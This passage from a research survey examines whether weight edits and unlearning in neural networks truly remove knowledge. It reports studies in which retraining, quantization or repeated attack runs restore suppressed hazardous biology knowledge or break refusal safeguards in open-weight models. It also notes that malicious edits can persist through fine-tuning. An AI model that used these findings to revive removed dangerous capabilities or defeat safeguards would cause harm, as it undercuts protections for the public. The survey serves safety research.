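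Results on hazardous knowledge are more mixed. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods by asking the treated models reformulated versions of the WMDP biology questions. Reformulation made little difference to most methods, but ELM lost much of its effect under one kind of rewording. Four of the methods that held up had also lowered the models' scores on general knowledge, so part of their apparent forgetting may be a broader loss of ability. Resistance to rewording is also a weaker requirement than resistance to further training.

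The results are also harder to interpret because models treated with RMU often failed to reply with one of the four answer letters, and the researchers scored those replies as guesses. When these models did reply with a letter, they were right more often than their overall score suggests.

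## Whether locating the mechanism makes an edit safer

An edit that changes too much or too little may have changed the wrong weights. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, hope that knowing which parts produce a behaviour will let an editor change it without affecting anything else. Binary patching depends on such knowledge, because a new bounds check works only if it is on the path to the faulty copy. The evidence in networks is mixed, and an early test in 2023 produced evidence against the idea.

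### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

ROME's designers used causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit. This method restores parts of a normal run to see where the right answer comes back, and they averaged its results over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the tracing result for a single fact predicts where that fact is easiest to edit.

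They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded how much of the lost probability returned. Many facts showed up outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

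At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If facts were easiest to edit where the model stores them, the correlation would be positive. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

Those two percentages may understate the value of tracing, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 points.

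Tracing was still useful because it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best on average. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, which would leave the old fact in the network.

### How an edit can use a layer that does not hold the fact

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers a mechanism for this. An MLP's second matrix has more inputs than outputs, so many input directions have no effect on its output. In GPT-2 small, the matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, which leaves at least 2,304 such dimensions. Activations in those dimensions can still differ from one subject to another.

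Suppose a layer has only two activations. The matrix multiplies the first by zero and uses the second to push the answer towards "Rome". The Eiffel Tower produces (−1, 0) and the Colosseum (1, 0), so this layer plays no part in telling Paris from Rome. Copying both of the Colosseum's activations into the Eiffel Tower's run doesn't change the answer.

Suppose a researcher copies only the part that lies along the diagonal (1, 1). For the Eiffel Tower this part is (−0.5, −0.5), and for the Colosseum it is (0.5, 0.5). Replacing the Eiffel Tower's part with the Colosseum's turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The layer then pushes the answer towards "Rome" through a pathway that neither prompt had used. A rank-one edit can do this permanently, by making the matrix respond to the first number.

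In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found single directions that changed a recalled fact in this way. The effect disappeared when they removed the component that the matrix ignores, and copying the MLP's whole activation did almost nothing. They also showed that ROME edits in a wide range of middle layers are approximately equivalent to such interventions. In a different task, such a direction existed even after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer held the fact.

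### Editing weights whose role is known

It is hard to test whether editing the right weights would be better, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore fixed the location in advance in *LACUNA*. They trained models with one billion and seven billion parameters on personal details of invented people, whom they divided into groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random. They then applied unlearning methods and checked which weights these changed.

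On their scale, 0.5 means that a method did not single out the weights holding the unwanted details, and 1 means that it did so perfectly. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. The researchers also restricted a simple method, gradient difference, to the correct weights. It scored 0.915, made the model forget slightly more than SimNPO did, and did less harm to the model's general abilities. After further training on other people's details, the model edited this way also leaked the fewest forgotten addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted this further training equally well.

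This is good evidence that location can matter, but the setting is artificial. The chosen weights were scattered evenly through the matrices, so a method that selects whole layers or modules was unlikely to score much above chance. An ordinary model may not store a fact in any small set of weights.

The same search method may choose different locations each time it runs. *Where, What, and How to Forget* repeated its search with different random seeds and compared the modules chosen. The number of modules two runs shared, divided by the number that either run chose, was about 0.65 to 0.74. At that overlap, two runs that each picked 100 modules would share about 79 to 85. The paper suggests that neighbouring modules with similar influence can substitute for one another.

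### Where a signal passes and where it starts

Causal tracing measures activations, so it may pick out a part that only passes on a signal from earlier layers, much as a program can crash far from the mistake that caused it. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such parts from those that produce the signal. They paired Llama base models of 3 to 13 billion parameters with versions trained to follow instructions. In one test they copied a single part's activations from the trained model into the base model, and in the other they copied the part's weights. Both times they measured how much of the trained model's internal signal for an instruction the copying reproduced.

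For an instruction to answer in capital letters, the activation test pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers. The weight test pointed more to individual neurons in early layers, and the two lists overlapped little. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it, while restoring the early neurons recovered much more. An editor who relied on activations might therefore block the signal at the heads and leave the weights that produce it in place.

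The neurons found for one instruction usually restored that instruction best, but they also partly restored others, so removing them would probably have side effects. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) makes a related distinction between the MLPs that look up a fact and the parts that tracing picks out by their effect on the output. It compares both with an equal number of randomly chosen parameters.

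### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Even an accurate choice among layers, heads and neurons can be too coarse, so parameter decomposition looks for better units. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the AI company Goodfire, write each weight matrix as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term before Δ is a rank-one matrix, like a ROME update. It reads how strongly the incoming activations point along V and writes that multiple of U to the output. Δ is whatever these terms leave out.

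Countless sums of this kind add up to W, so training has to find a useful one. A second network gives every part an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. Training then multiplies each part by some number between its importance and 1, and compares the resulting output with the original model's. This leaves a part with importance 1 unchanged, but can shrink a part with importance 0 by any amount, even to zero. Penalties keep the importances low, so that each token relies on few parts, and discourage parts that do several jobs.

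Some of the multipliers are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the combination that changes the output most. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. The search finds such pairs, so the method has to treat both parts as important. The search also rules out a decomposition with a separate part for every training example, which could reproduce all the outputs without describing how the model works. Tests of reassembly tools insert NOPs for a similar reason, to expose errors that stay hidden when the code doesn't move.

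Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The result has about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average token needs 205. They then used an adversarial search to find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal changes the model's output most. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. A value of 0.7 corresponds roughly to halving the probabilities of the words the original model expects. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of these parts severely damages the output.

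### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

To try the parts out on an edit, the researchers chose one in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and rarely to colons elsewhere. They kept V, so the part would respond to the same text, and replaced U with a vector that favours the letter "o". They expected the model to complete emoticons as ":o" and to treat other colons as before. The new matrix was

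W′ = W − (U + αu)Vᵀ

where u is a vector of length one that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. This removes UVᵀ and puts −αuVᵀ in its place. The minus sign is needed because the activation along V is negative when this part responds.

The edit made "o" more likely after the start of an emoticon, as predicted. The researchers then measured side effects by how much the edited model diverged from the original. They compared the two models on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon's first character, and on text sampled from across the dataset where the chosen part was unimportant.

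For comparison, they trained small additions to the same matrix with LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique. The training rewarded "o" in emoticons and penalized changes to the surrounding tokens. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the nearby text less than the hand edit did, but the rest of the dataset more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

Ordinary training therefore made the cleaner edit when it had enough examples. But the researchers had used the chosen part to find those examples, so the decomposition helped with both edits. They describe the experiment as preliminary and the example as cherry-picked, since the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. They also used the first editing technique they tried, and the layer after the edit may have caused some of the side effects.

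### Chosen parts against random parts

One favourable example can't show whether chosen parts are generally better targets than random ones. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai compared the two directly in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026). They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, using both Goodfire's method and their own, ASPD. ASPD links each part to a feature, a recurring pattern in the activations, and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final output.

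The researchers trained a separate network to identify features in the matrix's output, so that the score would not depend on ASPD's own features. They selected one or more target features, removed the parts with the largest estimated effect on them, and ran the model on a million tokens. The score was the change in the target features divided by the change in the others. They divided this score by the score for removing the same number of randomly chosen parts, so a ratio of 1 means the method did no better than random selection.

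| Model | ASPD, one feature | ASPD, several features | Goodfire's method, one feature | Goodfire's method, several features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

ASPD's results show that choosing which parts to edit can help a lot, but the edits were still far from clean. Even with ASPD, when the researchers targeted one feature in Qwen, that feature changed only about 5% as much as the others did. The test measured internal features, so it doesn't show how the edits would affect the model's answers.

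Goodfire's method probably failed before any editing began. Cao and colleagues showed a language model five pieces of text, four that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For parts from the two larger models, it was right 20% and 22% of the time, about the same as the 20% expected from guessing. The parts had no recognizable meaning, so removing them is weak evidence of what a successful decomposition would allow. Cao and colleagues also used the method on a single matrix, while Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed almost a whole model.

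Even if the mechanism were located perfectly, an edit would still have some side effects, because different behaviours share the same weights. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a weight matrix among concepts according to how much each concept uses each direction of the matrix's input. If cat photographs account for 90% of the activity in one direction, subtracting the cats' share removes 90% of the matrix's response to that direction, for dogs as well as cats. Erasing one class this way from a ten-class image classifier left accuracy on the other classes largely intact, so the overlap that mattered was apparently small. Closely related subjects in a language model may overlap more.

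### Recovering only the mechanisms behind chosen inputs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) describes a way to decompose only what the model uses on inputs the editor cares about. Everything else stays in Δ. On the chosen inputs, the training removes some or all of Δ, so the simple parts have to reproduce the output by themselves. On ordinary text, Δ stays in place, and the training penalizes any need for the simple parts. For code in CSS, a language for styling web pages, this method took about 7% of the computation of Goodfire's full decomposition.

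One test of editing used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model could complete both lines. The method found 248 parts of the model, some of which affected only one of the two lines. Removing those parts stopped the model from completing the abbreviation in that line, while the divergence from the original model stayed below 0.01 on almost all ordinary text.

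The researchers then swapped the U vectors within two pairs of parts. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even inside longer programs. On most ordinary text the divergence stayed below 0.1, including places where the original model had predicted "np" or "pd" for other reasons. Training had never rewarded parts for working after a swap, so this result is stronger evidence that the parts correspond to real mechanisms. However, the researchers tried only these two pairs, and they describe short memorized phrases as an easy target.

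They also ran a simpler decomposition on only the two import lines, without ordinary text. It reproduced the model's answers to both lines, but removing its parts badly disturbed the model elsewhere. Two short prompts use only a few directions in the activations, so they don't constrain how the parts respond to other directions. For example, if every studied activation is a multiple of (1, 0), a part that reads (1, 0) and one that reads (1, 5) respond identically. But only the second responds to the activation (0, 1), and it responds strongly.

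The full version of the targeted method can still miss backup mechanisms. If two mechanisms can each produce the same answer, training rewards keeping one and leaving the other in Δ. This happened in a toy model that the researchers had trained to do the same task twice, and they saw signs of it in the CSS decomposition, though not for numpy and pandas. Removing only the mechanism the method found would be an incomplete fix.

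### From the studied inputs to the rest

The models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones people use. Some openly released models have a trillion parameters, about 15,000 times as many as the model with the emoticon edit. Cao and colleagues' largest model had eight billion parameters, but they decomposed only one of its matrices. Vigouroux and Sharkey call their model "tiny by frontier-model standards" and warn that larger ones may bring unforeseen problems.

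Two decompositions can also agree on the studied inputs but divide the model differently. On the four-layer model, the targeted method accounted for the two import lines with 77 parts, while Goodfire's full decomposition used 1,708 for the same lines. One reason is that parts that always respond together on the chosen inputs can merge into one. They may respond separately on other inputs, so removing the merged part could change the model's behaviour in ways an editor would have no reason to expect from the smaller decomposition.

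Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much adversarial robustness a decomposition needs. They suggest judging this by the removals that editors are likely to make and the inputs they care about. But a deployed model also receives inputs that its editors never considered, and nobody yet knows whether an account that is faithful on the studied inputs can be used to predict an edit's effects on these other inputs. Researchers could test this by recording an edit's expected effects before making it, then checking them on kinds of text that weren't used to produce the decomposition.

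## Tests that try to bring the removed behaviour back

Most of the experiments so far tested a weight edit soon after making it, but people usually change an edited model again. They fine-tune it for a new task, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or, if they want the removed knowledge back, retrain it on that subject. Researchers make the same three kinds of change and measure how much of the removed behaviour returns.

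### Factual edits after ordinary fine-tuning

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The researchers changed up to 10,000 facts in a model, then fine-tuned it on unrelated material, mostly multiple-choice questions that test common sense. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA and its variant DoRA train small additions to them. The table shows how many of 1,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, worked before and after fine-tuning.

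| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

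Fine-tuning with LoRA cut the success rate of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 2 from 93.23% to 50.45%. The paper calls this the largest fall, but in its own figures full fine-tuning cut the rate further, to 24.36%. On GPT-J, LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning, which did almost none. Someone editing a model therefore can't assume that one type of fine-tuning always preserves more edits. Someone who suspects that a downloaded model contains malicious edits also can't rely on fine-tuning to remove them, since about half of AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 2 still worked after LoRA.

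In one row the success rate went up, because some edits start to work only after fine-tuning. For example, one edit should have changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, but the edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" after it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that another edit in the same batch had been suppressing the word "English", and that fine-tuning removed that edit.

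Gains like this can hide losses, so the researchers also define an edit flip ratio:

edit flip ratio = (edits that worked before fine-tuning but fail after it) / (edits that worked before fine-tuning)

Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first. Fine-tuning then breaks 18 of them and makes 8 of the other 10 work. The success rate falls only from 90% to 80%, but the flip ratio, the share of initially working edits that fine-tuning breaks, is 18/90, or 20%.

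The published ratios are hard to interpret. They cover only GPT-J, and the highest is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits followed by LoRA. But the success rate in that case fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, which would mean that at least 44% of the working edits failed. The two measures apparently count success differently, perhaps because one gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

### Why pretrained facts last longer

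Fine-tuning can make a model forget ordinary facts too, so the decay of edits is hard to interpret without a comparison to unedited facts. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) changed 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and also tracked 100 facts that the model had learned in pretraining. They removed every fine-tuning text that contained an important word from either set, so the new training could neither teach nor contradict the facts.

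The edited models gave about 80% of the pretrained facts both before and after four kinds of fine-tuning. The edits all worked at first, but with most combinations of editing method and fine-tuning, a smaller share of the edits survived than of the pretrained facts. MALMEN's edits, however, lasted about as well as pretrained facts, except when the researchers fine-tuned the model on other short factual statements. ROME's edits survived that kind of fine-tuning best.

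Fine-tuning undid an edit even when the edited model was highly confident in the new answer. The original model gave "Microsoft" a probability of 25.8% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. ROME changed the answer to "Apple", with a probability of 99.2%. Less than halfway through the first pass over the fine-tuning text, the probability of "Apple" had fallen to 29.7%. After two passes, the top three answers were Intel, Nokia and Google.

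The removed answer, "Microsoft", did not come back. When an edit faded, the model usually gave a related word and rarely the original answer. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern after changing the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". Fine-tuning thus tends to give users a third answer that nobody has checked, rather than restoring the original.

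Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last longer than edits because the model learned them from many different sentences and stores them across many layers. An edit is stored in one or a few layers and often depends on a single phrasing. When they fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, edits survived as well as pretrained facts did. Those layers are far above the edited one.

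Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 2, but this looks like the result of a copying error. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, they give a success rate of 90.55% when they fine-tuned all layers and 60.30% when they left the edited layers unchanged. The 90.55% is identical to a figure they report elsewhere for GPT-2 XL, and their main results for Llama 2 put success after fine-tuning all layers at 49% to 57%. By those figures, leaving the edited layers unchanged helped slightly.

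Freezing an edited layer can't fully protect the edit, because the edit works only if the earlier layers produce the right key, and fine-tuning those layers changes the key. This may also be why AlphaEdit's edits often decayed more than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit's edits depend only on the part of a key that lies in rarely used directions. That part is usually small, so a modest change in the key can alter most of it.

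### Recovery without any of the forgotten data

Ideally, unlearning produces a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Training a model without that data for comparison usually takes too much compute, but Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used image classifiers small enough to make it practical. They could therefore distinguish suppression from deletion more clearly than is possible in experiments on large language models.

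The researchers trained their main classifier on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes that looked unlike most others. They chose unusual pictures because a model can often recognize a typical aeroplane without having trained on that photograph. A classifier trained from scratch without the 500 pictures got slightly under half of them right.

Several unlearning methods brought the original classifier down to about the same level, so they passed the usual test. The researchers then trained each classifier a little more, using only the retained pictures.

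| Classifier | Accuracy on forgotten pictures | After more training on retained pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch without them | about 50% | about 50% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or random relabelling | about 50% | nearly 100% |

The retained pictures can't have taught the classifiers to recognize the forgotten ones, or the classifier trained from scratch would have improved too. The missing 50 points must have come from information that unlearning had left in the weights. All three methods had only suppressed the behaviour, though they work differently. SCRUB pushes the model's answers on the forget set away from the original ones, Circuit Breakers disrupts internal activations much as RMU does, and random relabelling trains the model on wrong labels.

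The result also held for a larger classifier, for a set of pictures in 100 classes, and for unusual pictures drawn from all ten classes. Recovery was somewhat weaker with new pictures of the same kind than with the retained training pictures. Repeating some of the original training data seems to help bring back the rest.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the vulnerable methods had barely moved the weights. They measured the distance between the original and unlearned models by squaring the change in every weight, adding the squares and taking the square root. Methods that produced larger distances generally resisted recovery better, so the researchers built two methods that increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage by training on the retained pictures. The other rewards distance from the original model during training. Both resisted recovery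 much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant models were the least accurate on new pictures.

A large distance between the original and edited weights doesn't by itself guarantee deletion. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights, but the network still computes the same function. Here, distance probably predicts resistance to the tests because noise and retraining disturb the stored information along with everything else.

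The experiment concerns memorized pictures, which are simpler than a subject like biology because each picture is either in the forget set or not. A model can infer some biology from chemistry and medicine. If it does so after unlearning, the method has not necessarily failed.

### When rounding restores knowledge

Quantization can restore knowledge without training, as in the case Yuan and Yuan traced to the unlearning software, but it doesn't always erase small edits. Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and an edit adds 0.01 to many weights. If the weights are spread evenly, about one in ten crosses a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.1. The average change is still 0.01, so a coarser version of the edit survives. But if the edited weights are all very close to zero, they all round to zero both before and after the edit, and the edit disappears. This fits Yuan and Yuan's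 case, in which the software's rounding had confined most of the edit to weights near zero.

The 2026 remedies change how the model stores or learns the edit. Yuan and Yuan's method preserves small updates on average during training. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* trains the edit as a LoRA addition. Earlier work on language models, cited by Siddiqui and colleagues, suggested a higher learning rate so that unlearning changes the weights more.

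Quantizing Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers did not restore their accuracy on the forgotten pictures. That accuracy stayed the same until the precision approached eight bits, when the classifiers stopped working altogether. This is weak evidence that the classifiers would resist the compression that affects language models, because none of them still worked at four bits.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, offer better evidence that recovery is not inevitable. They made 150 unlearned versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters, using eight methods and many settings. They then compressed to four bits the versions that seemed to have forgotten and were still useful. One measure of memorization scored 0.970 for stability, where 1 means no change. By their formula, that corresponds to a typical change of about 6% in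 the measure. This is an average, so a few models could still have recovered a lot.

### Measuring what remains inside

Trying every kind of later training and compression would be slow, so Lee, Kim and Jo propose a score for how deep the unlearning goes. It requires three models: the original, the unlearned one, and a retained model that was not trained on the forget set.

The researchers give the original, retained and unlearned models the same question and correct answer. At one layer, they replace the original model's hidden states with the retained model's, at the positions where the model predicts the answer. This lowers the log probability of the answer by an amount D, which measures the knowledge that the original model has at that layer and the retained model lacks. They then repeat the test with the unlearned model's hidden states and measure the new drop, E. If unlearning has deleted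 the knowledge, E should be about as large as D. If the knowledge is still in the copied states, the original model can use it, and E is close to zero.

Each layer gets the ratio E/D, limited to between 0 and 1. The final score averages these ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger D and leaving out those where D is negligible. Here is an example with two layers:

| Layer | D | E | E/D |
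|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The score is (2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.80) / 3.0, or about 0.43, so more than half of the knowledge is still readable.

To check the score, the researchers applied it to models trained on only part of the forget set. A model trained without 10% of the set scored 0.15, and one trained without 50% scored 0.50. The score also separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it better than 19 other measures did. It correctly ranked 97.1% of the pairs containing one model from each group. ROUGE, which compares the wording of a model's answer with the correct one, correctly ranked 72.2%.

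The new score also came first in an overall ranking that included stability under compression and brief retraining. But the researchers had changed the stability formula themselves, and a different formula might change the ranking. A bigger practical problem is that computing the score requires a retained model, and a developer who already had one could release it instead of using unlearning.

### Retraining on the removed subject

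Shilov and colleagues compared how quickly different models regained knowledge of biology by training each on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. Some of the models had originally been trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, while a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

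| How the researchers removed biology | Training steps to recover | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million tokens |

The full training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The model treated with RMU recovered with about a tenth of that amount, while the SGTM model needed two-thirds, which is much closer to relearning the subject from scratch.

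SGTM also left the model slightly worse at other subjects, and a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. To check this, the researchers stopped the training of a weakly filtered model early, so that its general ability matched the SGTM model's. In the later stages of retraining, the SGTM model recovered no more slowly than this model. General weakness may therefore explain SGTM's small advantage over the weak filter, but it could hardly explain a sevenfold difference from RMU.

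In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on much larger models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models showed no measurable loss of other abilities.

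They then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but did not change the filtered models' hazardous-knowledge scores, so unrelated training brought knowledge back only in models that had once learned it. This nearly repeats Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment, but uses language models, with the filtered model in place of the classifier trained from scratch.

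Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. But it has to happen before training, so a developer with a finished model would have to repeat the whole training run.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not a lot, because someone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power. Even the WMDP datasets and questions, a mostly harmless stand-in for dangerous information, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

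Models trained on filtered data could still use an answer if it appeared in a passage they were given, and no amount of filtering can fix this. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented it, but no model withstood retraining combined with supplied text. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour such as toxic language, which a model can produce without precise facts.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

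Distillation can provide some of the benefit of filtering without labelling all the training data. It trains a new model, the student, to give the same probabilities as an existing one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used it to test whether a model's outputs can show that it has forgotten something.

Researchers trained one language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly on Korean and English text. But when the researchers trained the students on Korean, the one that started as the bilingual model learned it much faster. The one that started from random weights learned at about the same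 speed as the English-only model.

The two students had nearly identical outputs, but one still had useful traces of Korean in its weights. An evaluator who looked only at the outputs could not have told which. This is a strong reason to include retraining in any test of unlearning, even if the edited model already answers as it should.

The English-only teacher would not exist in practice, so the researchers replaced it with a bilingual model after using ordinary unlearning to make it forget Korean. Students that started from random weights learned to behave like this teacher without picking up its hidden knowledge. They relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The results were similar for arithmetic, where the researchers removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

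How much distillation helps depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU left accuracy at 62% on the problems to keep and 6.8% on those to forget. Another method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the problems to forget, left accuracy at 80% and 1.3%. Distillation made the removed behaviour harder to bring back with both methods, but it helped less with RMU.

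Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the original to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.8 paired with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 + 0.01, or 0.41. The damaged model then learns to match the outputs of the undamaged one. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair.

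At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. For a large model, that is still a lot of computation. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones, and if they unlearn the subject first, they get much of this protection for little extra computation. The main experiments used language models with only 100 million parameters. UNDO also made unlearning more resistant to relearning on the WMDP questions, a more realistic test.

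*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes the model's weights with random ones during unlearning, to bring the model closer to its state before training. This is meant to give the weights a high condition number, which means that training progresses quickly in some directions and very slowly in others, so relearning should take longer. LOCUS, the other recent method designed with relearning in mind, also slows recovery without preventing it.

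### Small changes in the test

The strength of a claim that a safeguard resists attack depends on how hard people have tried to break the safeguard. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two safeguards that their developers had tested with some care. RepNoise is meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after hostile fine-tuning, and TAR to keep hazardous knowledge inaccessible. TAR's developers had reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of retraining in tests with 28 attacks.

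Qi and colleagues first repeated the developers' own attacks on the released models. For RepNoise, they used the original code and settings but shuffled the training examples, and ran each attack five times. At two of the settings, the worst of the five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. Repeated runs with different random choices also broke TAR. Different training software, slightly different settings or a small change to the format of the test questions could change the results just as much.

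An attacker can keep the best of many attempts, so an average over attempts is misleading. If each attempt succeeds one time in five, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and with 20 attempts it rises to about 99%.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly what a protection should withstand, as the makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. Likewise, the results for filtering, SGTM and distillation apply only to the kinds of retraining that researchers tried. TAR did well in its developers' tests on language models but added no resistance when Siddiqui and colleagues tested it on image classifiers.

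### Closed models and released weights

RMU's failure after 50 steps of hostile retraining matters less for a model that a company keeps on its own servers than for one that anybody can download, because users of a closed model usually can't change its weights. The greater danger for a closed model is that the company will undo its own edit. Ordinary fine-tuning, or compression to make the model cheaper to run, can weaken a correction or revive unlearned material. The company can guard against this by repeating its tests after every change, including compression. It can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, and withdraw a version that fails.

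This protection is weaker if the company lets customers fine-tune the model. A customer might then undo an edit, either deliberately or by accident while training on harmless data. Users may also supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. Filtering the training data does not by itself stop the model from using that information, although adding Circuit Breaking did in tests by O'Brien and colleagues.

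Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can make the people who download them use filters or return their copies. Those people can retrain the model as often as they like and keep the best result. Suppressing knowledge in these models therefore offers little protection, and the useful measure is how much effort it takes to restore the knowledge. On present evidence, knowledge is hardest to restore when the material was left out of training. SGTM and distillation come close to this in small models, but nobody has shown that they do so in models as large as the leading ones.

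The developer of a closed model can still learn something from retraining tests that ordinary questions wouldn't reveal. O'Brien and colleagues note that resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that a model lacks the internal mechanisms for a harmful behaviour. If long retraining on the subject can't bring the knowledge back, a cleverly worded prompt probably won't either.

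## The record of fixes after release

A released fix runs for years on inputs nobody planned, while attackers study it for mistakes, whereas laboratory tests last hours or weeks under conditions researchers choose. The best evidence on how released fixes turn out comes from open-source software, because anyone can read its code and change history.

### How many security fixes fail

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined 4,080 security fixes in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that about 7% of fixes left the flaw partly open and about 5% caused new errors.

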